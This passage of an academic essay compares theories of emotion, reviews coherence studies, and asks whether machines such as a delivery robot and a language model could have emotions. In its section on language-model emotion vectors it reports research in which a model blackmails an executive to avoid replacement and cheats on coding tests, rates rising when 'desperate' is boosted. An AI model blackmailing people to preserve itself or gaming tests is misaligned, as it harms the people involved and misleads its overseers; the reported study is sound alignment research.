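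Zerwas and colleagues tested time lags more directly by calculating coherence for the same film while allowing delays of up to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15 seconds. Going from 1 second to 10 raised the link between feeling and behaviour from 0.41 to 0.47 and the link between feeling and skin conductance from 0.37 to 0.40. The link between feeling and heartbeats stayed close to zero at every delay. Part of this small rise may come from having more correlations to choose from when longer delays are allowed. Ignoring lags of a few seconds therefore doesn't seem to reduce measured coherence much, though slower responses such as hormones could take minutes.

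Finally, the links may not follow a straight line. Suppose a hiker's heart slows while she watches a distant bear and speeds up as it comes closer. If her sense of danger rises from 1 to 5 while her heart rate goes 74, 71, 70, 71, 74, the correlation is zero, although her sense of danger completely determines her heart rate. All nine of the studies that Mauss and colleagues consider best suited to measuring coherence used ordinary correlations, which miss a link like this. The model in the video game study allowed for such links, but its purpose was to find moments of synchronization, not to compare curved links with straight ones. This reply is therefore largely untested. Defenders also need to predict the shape of the curve beforehand, because the reply would be too easy if they could pick any curve that fits.

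Some studies may have underestimated how closely feelings and bodily changes are linked because participants used a dial to rate only how pleasant their feelings were. Bodily changes tend to follow how aroused people feel more closely than how pleasant the feeling is. In an Austrian study with 15 film clips, brief rises in skin conductance correlated at 0.57 with arousal but at only 0.22 with pleasantness. The frowning muscle showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.20 for arousal and 0.39 for pleasantness.

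### Two components, or a component and an emotion?

A researcher who wants to show that fear raises skin conductance can easily record skin conductance, but has to identify when people are afraid by means such as their ratings, their faces, or a frightening film that works through their appraisals. Moors points out that the result is a link between two components, not between a component and fear. For example, when Ekman and Levenson's participants moved their facial muscles and their bodies responded, this linked the motor component to the somatic one. Studies in which people match photographs of faces to emotion words show even less, because they link a component to a label.

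A feeling theorist can reply that the dial does measure fear, because fear is the feeling. But she must already have adopted that definition to describe the correlation as one between fear and skin conductance. A motivation theorist could say that neither of the things measured was the fear.

One could also reply that "fear" is a name for the whole package, so researchers need only show a strong link among all the components. Moors accepts this as a possible strategy for those who believe in separate basic emotions, but sets two conditions. One is that the components of one emotion must go together more than the components of different emotions do. For instance, fleeing must go with feeling afraid more than with feeling angry. Researchers can't test this with a dial that runs from unpleasant to pleasant, because fear and anger are both unpleasant.

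The links must also hold between whole patterns, not just single features. People may furrow their brows when something gets in the way of their goals, whether they are angry, afraid or working hard on a crossword. A strong link between frowning and this appraisal wouldn't show that anger has its own pattern of components. The same is true of the Cypriot students, who frowned more as the film became more unpleasant. People also smile when they are proud, embarrassed or in pain, so smiles can follow amusement closely during a comedy without being a reliable sign of amusement elsewhere.

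Scherer doesn't need separate packages for fear and anger, because he thinks there are many more emotions than these. But he needs evidence about most of the components at once, and studies of pairs provide this only if they cover enough pairs. Mauss and colleagues found too few good studies of the link between behaviour and physiology to draw conclusions about it, so nearly everything known about coherence concerns how closely other components follow the feeling. This makes the feeling look like the standard for the other components, but the studies don't support that view because their design assumes it.

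### What weak coherence means for each view

Weak coherence hardly matters to Reisenzein's theory. If surprise is a feeling, a raised eyebrow is one of its possible effects, and many things can prevent it. Weak coherence does matter to anyone who hopes to measure feelings by recording the heart. It is also a bigger problem for James than for Reisenzein, because James thinks an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes, and one would expect this feeling to follow the body fairly closely. He could reply that a few sensors miss most of the bodily changes people feel. The higher coherence of meditators also fits his view quite well, if they notice more of their bodily changes.

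If an emotion is the whole episode, its components must be present but need not rise and fall together. If a frightened man's heart beats at a steady 120 and he keeps his dial at 8 for a minute, both components are present, but no correlation can be calculated because neither varies. For this view, the important question is how often components are missing altogether. One of Reisenzein's students who was surprised but kept a still face had no emotion under the strict rule, but could have had one under Clore and Ortony's rule if two other components were present.

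Evidence of weak coordination would damage Scherer's view the most. Current evidence counts against the idea that emotions tightly synchronize the whole organism, at least when people watch films. It doesn't refute his definition, which requires no particular level of synchronization and includes components that most studies haven't measured. To refute it, researchers would have to measure all five components in people who were really frightened, allow for nonlinear relationships and delays, and still find no more coherence than in people looking at abstract shapes.

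Weak coherence fits Russell's view best, because he expects the links to be loose. Moors can accept it too, because she thinks that strong causes can produce weak correlations when other causes are also at work. But strong coherence wouldn't refute Russell. The psychologist James Coan imagines a bear charging at someone. The person needs a plan to get away, and running requires a faster heartbeat. Each response could solve a separate problem, and they would still occur together without a fear mechanism controlling them all. At the zoo, the same person might feel afraid of a bear without any urge to run or any change in heart rate, because the situation requires neither. Russell adds that people tend to call an episode an emotion when everything in it fits together, so the clearest examples will look coherent whatever causes them.

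Experiments that change one component and leave the others alone could help to decide between these causal explanations, but they couldn't show which component is the fear. If every pair of the cyclist's five components had a correlation of 1, each would predict the others perfectly, so the correlations would be no reason to identify the fear with one component rather than another. A feeling theorist would say that fear has very reliable causes and effects, and Scherer would say that the fear was highly synchronized. If every correlation were zero, the feeling theorist would still say that the cyclist was afraid as long as she felt afraid, but Scherer would say that she wasn't having an emotion.

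## What each view implies for artificial systems with only some components

Nick's heart would race at the sight of a spider if he hadn't taken the drug, but a machine may lack a component altogether because nobody built it in. This makes a machine a harder test of what each view requires. Four systems, each defined by the components it has, show where the views disagree.

The appraisal program has a list of goals and assesses how events affect them. When it receives the input that a car has swung out, it prints "relevant, harmful, hard to control" and does nothing else. *Computational Models of Emotion*, by Marsella, Gratch and Petta, describes a growing field that builds models of emotional processes for both basic research and practical uses.

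The expressive robot smiles, frowns and changes its tone of voice on cue. Scherer mentions an eighteenth-century forerunner, a mechanical lady built by the Swiss watchmakers Pierre and Henri-Louis Jaquet-Droz. It played the harmonium while moving its head, eyes and lips, and breathing, in time with the music.

One example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model (a program trained to predict text) made by the AI company Anthropic. It contains internal patterns that correspond to emotion concepts and alter what it writes.

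When a car swings out, a hypothetical delivery robot appraises it as a threat to its delivery. This appraisal makes the robot drop its other plans, brake, divert power from the parcel heater to the sensors, and sound the horn. Researchers have worked on parts of such a design. Bryson and Tanguy, in *Simplifying the Design of Human-Like Behaviour*, treat emotion in virtual actors as a state that influences the choice of action and lasts longer than a simple reaction but not as long as lifelong learning. *Emotional metacontrol of attention* models an agent as two coupled controllers, one for its physical surroundings and one for its social surroundings, and treats emotions as arising from their interaction.

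### The verdicts

The table shows whether each system could have an emotion. Anything with the right function counts as the component, which is a generous assumption. The exception is feeling, which here means conscious experience.

| System | Feeling view | Evaluation view | Whole episode (all five components) | Whole episode (any two) | Synchronization view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal program | No | Yes | No | No | No |
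| Expressive robot | No | No | No | No | No |
| Language model | Undetermined | Undetermined | No | Yes | Undetermined |
| Delivery robot | Undetermined | Yes | Undetermined | Yes | Undetermined |

All five views imply the same thing about the expressive robot. Scherer distinguishes "push" effects, in which internal processes produce a person's expressions, from "pull" effects, in which social expectations do, as with a polite smile at a dull party. The robot's expressions are all pull effects, which helps explain why the views agree.

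Only the evaluation view counts the appraisal program as having an emotion. Most people would find that absurd, since the program seems no more afraid than the road engineer at his dangerous junction. A defender of the view could reply that the program doesn't really appraise anything, because nothing matters to it. If someone deleted a goal from its list, it would stop classifying cars as harmful and would be no worse off.

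This reply is plausible, but the defender then has to say what makes a goal a system's own, and two possible answers both rely on a component other than evaluation. One is that a system's own goals are those that move it to act. This excludes the program and includes the delivery robot, but it makes motivation part of evaluation. The other is that a system's own goals are those whose frustration feels bad, which brings in feeling.

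The lenient rule has the opposite problem. A phone with 5 per cent battery left dims its screen and shows a warning. If saving power counts as a bodily change and the warning counts as an expression, the phone has two components at once and therefore an emotion. The delivery robot's Yes in that column is therefore weak evidence that it has an emotion.

### What Scherer asks of an artificial agent

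Scherer's 2009 article is about building a virtual agent that can "display humanlike emotions" and respond suitably to human ones, both of which an agent could do without having emotions.

In his 2010 chapter, he first describes "service robots", which recognise a customer's mood and show regret or enjoyment when the job calls for it. He says such a robot "is not supposed to have any emotion". He then discusses agents "actually capable of having emotions, albeit only virtual or artificial ones", which he calls a loftier aim.

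Scherer thinks engineers could aim to build agents that have emotions, but he doesn't claim that any agent has them yet. He also doesn't explain whether "artificial" emotions would be real, as artificial light is real light, or imitations, like artificial flowers. If an episode is an emotion because its components synchronize in response to appraisal, and those components needn't be biological, then the robot's fear should be real fear. His phrase "albeit only" suggests that he wasn't so sure.

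For the more ambitious aim, Scherer requires an agent to have skills that a service robot can do without: appraising events realistically, regulating its reactions, expressing itself suitably, and reading other people's emotions. These are requirements for being *good* at emotions. A person who panics at harmless things and misreads everyone's face still has emotions, so an agent could also have emotions while failing most of these requirements.

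A second list, which bears more directly on the verdicts, describes the model of emotion that engineers should build into an agent. The model should have several interacting components that synchronize and then separate during an episode with a clear start and a less clear end. The agent should appraise events by its own goals, and these appraisals should prepare useful actions. The emotional state should change continuously as events unfold, and vary in intensity and duration.

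Scherer recommends appraisal theories for this purpose. He accepts that a simpler model, storing only how pleasant and how aroused the agent's state is, is enough for many applications. But one can always reduce a detailed appraisal to those two numbers, and cannot recover it from them. Appraisal theories also allow for emotions that are peculiar to machines. A delivery robot may have little use for disgust, but it might need a state for being far from a charger with a falling battery, even if no human language has a word for that state.

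Scherer's list doesn't clearly include consciousness. One item is called "qualia differences", and philosophers use "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, but under that heading he discusses only how finely a model should distinguish between emotions. An engineer could meet that requirement without knowing whether the agent felt anything.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 listed emotions, without using the emotion word. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories in total.

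The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for one emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were prominent in neutral text. They call the result an emotion vector, a pattern of activity characteristic of an emotion such as desperation.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking a painkiller, and only the dose changes. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

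To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers "steered" the model by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting one. In one scenario the model plays an office assistant that reads the company's email. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
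|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% |

These figures come from an early version of the model. The researchers couldn't use the final version because it too often recognised the scenario as a test.

In another experiment, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly increased it. The "blissful" vector raised the model's stated preference for activities, and the "hostile" vector lowered it.

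Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behavior modeled on those of emotional people and produced by representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim it feels anything, and they note that it has no heartbeat, hormones or face.

The vectors also mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. To look for a lasting record of a character's mood, the researchers trained a classifier. It did well on the kinds of dialogue it was trained on, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suggest that the model may instead recompute the emotion from earlier text when needed, though they acknowledge that they may have missed a lasting state.

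### Whose desperation?

If the "desperate" vector represents how badly things are going for the model, the evaluation view implies that the model has an emotion. Some evidence suggests that it does represent this. During a long programming job, the vector became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its budget and still had tasks to finish. This activation looks like an appraisal of an obstacle to the model's own goal.

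But in the blackmail scenario, the same vector became active when the model read the email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. The researchers found that the model uses the same vectors for the assistant's emotions as for those of the user and of characters in stories.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head to play the part well. The comparison fits the findings but doesn't settle the question. An actor playing a desperate man may or may not become desperate himself, and he has a life outside the part in which to find out. It isn't clear that the model has goals apart from those of the characters it plays. If the assistant's goals are the only ones in play and they govern what the model does, one could call them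 the model's own. The cell is marked "undetermined" as much because the idea of having one's own goals is unclear as because the data are incomplete.

We don't need to settle this to apply the lenient rule. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model chose blackmail more often and wrote in frantic capital letters. If a changed inclination counts as an urge and frantic writing counts as an expression, the model had two components.

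### Does the language model reorganize itself?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reject Anthropic's conclusion. They hold that an emotion must involve interpreting situations flexibly and reorganizing processing across several systems. When a person is frightened, for example, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares for action, and Goldenberg and Gross count these changes as parts of the fear. They argue that the model shows some of the flexible interpretation but not the reorganization. They don't object that it lacks a face, a pulse or perhaps any feeling.

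They argue that because the brain activity that goes with fear varies a good deal between people and occasions, a single, stable "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree, since they call the vectors representations of concepts. But averaging over 1,200 stories produces one pattern per emotion however much the stories differ, so part of the consistency comes from the method. The model's activity during particular episodes might vary as much as brain activity does.

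The argument about reorganization matters more for the synchronization view. Goldenberg and Gross point out that the model performs the same series of computations for every word it writes. They conclude that an emotion vector influences the output as any other feature of the context would, without narrowing attention or speeding anything up.

I don't think the fixed structure shows this. The wiring of the cyclist's brain hardly changes in two seconds either, but the activity in it does. Language models also give more weight to some earlier words than to others, and those weights depend on the text. Researchers could measure whether a rise in "desperate" concentrates that weight on a threat. The steering experiments mostly measured what the model chose and wrote, so they don't answer this question.

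Goldenberg and Gross have a stronger argument about speed, because a model's fixed series of computations can't run faster in an emergency. But the model could still reach a decision in fewer words, which researchers could also measure.

They say they would change their minds if they saw evidence that emotion-like representations produce sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the likelihood of different responses. Sofroniew and colleagues doubt that a state has to persist in a system that can look up its past whenever it needs to. For the synchronization view, persistence in the stored activity probably matters less than whether the components stay coordinated while the threat lasts. The episode could still be continuous in this sense if the model recomputed its desperation at every word and its choices and wording kept reflecting it.

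### When does a counterpart count?

The delivery robot has no heart, but it diverts power to where it needs it. Scherer's list of components gives the somatic component the function of regulating the system, so by that description the robot has one. Goldenberg and Gross support this focus on function with the example of collective fear. They see the signature of fear spread across the members of a threatened group when the group concentrates on the danger and makes decisions faster, even though no single body contains it.

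Others give the body a larger role. *SEAI* describes an artificial system modelled on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory, in which the body is necessary for producing consciousness and not just the place where it happens. *Beyond the computational-representational brain* argues that emotion emerges from an embodied system at several levels at once, from biochemistry to social behaviour. The brain's maps of the body track the body's state, while learning continually changes those maps. On this view, an algorithm doesn't seem able to explain emotion, though a model of the changing system might still simulate it.

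Whether a machine can have a counterpart to the bodily component of emotion depends on how closely the counterpart must resemble the original. If any regulation of resources is enough, a phone that dims its screen to save battery qualifies. If the counterpart needs adrenaline and blood, a machine can't qualify by definition. But then it is hard to say why those substances matter more than what they do, since a person with a mechanical heart pump can presumably still be afraid.

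A reasonable middle position is to judge a change by what it does within the episode. The cyclist's racing heart responds to the danger, supplies blood to the muscles she needs for braking, and limits what else her body can do. The robot's diverted power does the same kind of job. By contrast, a heart that flashes on a robot's screen only depicts a bodily change, and a language model that writes "my heart is pounding" only describes one. The study found nothing in the model that does the job of a racing heart, so the model fails the strict rule.

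The middle position won't satisfy a follower of James, who requires the robot to *feel* its power being diverted. Feeling is also hard to treat in terms of its function. Scherer gives it the function of monitoring the other components, and an engineer could easily add a program that does this. *SEAI* even reports that Damasio uses "feeling" for a still unconscious sensing of the body's state, which a robot with a few sensors might have. But showing that a machine monitors itself doesn't show that it is conscious, unless one already accepts that consciousness is a kind of monitoring. The delivery robot therefore has at most four of the five components for certain, and we can't tell whether it meets the strict rule until someone settles whether it has the fifth, feeling.

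### Three components out of five

Even if a critic denies that the robot's diverted power counts as a bodily change, the robot still has an appraisal, an urge to brake and a signal. These three components are just enough to meet the "all or most" requirement in Scherer's definition.

However, Scherer wrote the definition for organisms that have all five subsystems. Even Nick, whose heart stays steady, has a heart. The count still has to be out of five for every organism and machine, so the robot passes narrowly with three. If we counted only the subsystems a machine has, the robot would score three out of three, but a lamp with only two subsystems would score two out of two if it buzzed and flashed at the same time. The lamp would then have a stronger claim to an emotion than the patients who weep for no reason.

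It also matters which three components a system has. A video game character might have a changing face, a number labelled "heart rate" that slows it down, and a tendency to run, all set off by a timer. It has three of the five components, but Scherer's appraisal clause excludes it because it hasn't appraised anything. The delivery robot satisfies that clause if its goals are its own.

On the coordination view, even if the robot has enough components, it has an emotion only if they are also sufficiently synchronized. Without an agreed cut-off for synchronization, engineers could read every variable in the robot's software and still be unable to determine whether it has an emotion.

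### Components computed from one number

Engineers often store a machine's state as a single number. Suppose the delivery robot rates danger from 0 to 10 and calculates everything else from that:

- Speed in kilometres per hour is 10 minus the danger.
- Power to the sensors in watts is 20 plus 5 times the danger.
- The horn's volume in decibels is 8 times the danger.

Every pair of these components correlates perfectly, at 1 or –1, both when a car swings out and on an empty street where the danger drifts between 0.1 and 0.2. This robot can never change from relative independence to coordination, so on Scherer's view it never has an emotion. The changes aren't interrelated either, because the horn has no effect on the speed.

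A shared state needn't have this result. Suppose each component also has work of its own: the speed has to suit the timetable, the power the weather, and the horn the noise of the street. Each component then follows a mixture of its own demands and the danger. If *w* is the weight on the danger and 1 – *w* the weight on the component's own demands, and if all these influences are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between any two components is

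*w*² ÷ (*w*² + (1 – *w*)²).

If the sight of the car raises *w* from 0.1 to 0.8, the correlation rises from about 0.01 to 0.94. The components go from nearly independent to changing almost in unison, although a single danger rating still coordinates them. People may work partly like this too, since adrenaline reaches many organs at once, and those organs serve other functions the rest of the time.

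Computing the components from one state violates the independence condition only if nothing else influences them. An engineer could therefore satisfy the condition artificially by adding random noise to each component and switching it off whenever a car appeared, which would raise the correlations just as much. To exclude this, Scherer needs to require that the components affect one another. A robot would meet this requirement if hard braking drained the battery, a low battery limited the sensors, and poorer sensors made the next car more dangerous.

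Scherer recommends synchronization to engineers partly because it lets them build some coherence between a machine's responses into the model, which should make the model more stable. Built-in coherence is still real coherence, but a high level of it in such a machine is weak evidence of an emotion. An engineer would have to show that the components can also work independently.

There is a little evidence of this kind for the language model. In one programming task, increasing "desperate" made the model cheat more, but its writing stayed calm and methodical. Reducing "calm" made it cheat and also write in agitated outbursts. The model's choices and emotional tone can therefore vary separately or together, so its components aren't locked together like those of the simplest robot. Nobody has shown that these components go from independent to coordinated when something important happens to the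 model.

### Having an emotion and feeling something

A feeling theorist has to find out whether the language model or the delivery robot has experiences before saying whether it is afraid. LeDoux holds that verbal reports are the only reliable way to do that. The delivery robot gives none, while the language model gives them fluently because it learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings.

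Training also changes the model's reports. When researchers asked it at an earlier stage of training how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, it said it had no strong sense of self-preservation. After further training to make it an assistant, it said that if it had anything like continuous experience, there was something unsettling about becoming obsolete. The "brooding" vector was also more active at that point. The training might have changed what the model feels or only what it says, and neither the reports nor the vectors can show which.

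Reisenzein's signal can stay unconscious, so a robot that feels nothing might still have one. But the signal normally produces a feeling, and in a robot that never felt anything it wouldn't, so it would be hard to call it the same signal.

"Is it afraid?" and "Does it feel afraid?" are the same question only on the feeling view. Under the strict rule, a system that has an emotion must feel something, but a system that feels something may lack another component and so have no emotion. On the other three views, the delivery robot could be afraid of the car without experiencing anything. A machine might also have experiences that aren't emotions, such as seeing red.

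Anthropic's researchers and their critics therefore disagree about whether the language model has functional emotions, not about whether it is conscious. Sofroniew and colleagues leave consciousness open, and Goldenberg and Gross don't require it. They could all agree on whether the model feels anything and still have this disagreement. Following Moors, they could also drop the word "emotion" and ask only whether the "desperate" vector narrows the model's attention. Someone who wants to know whether the model can suffer would still need to know whether it feels anything.
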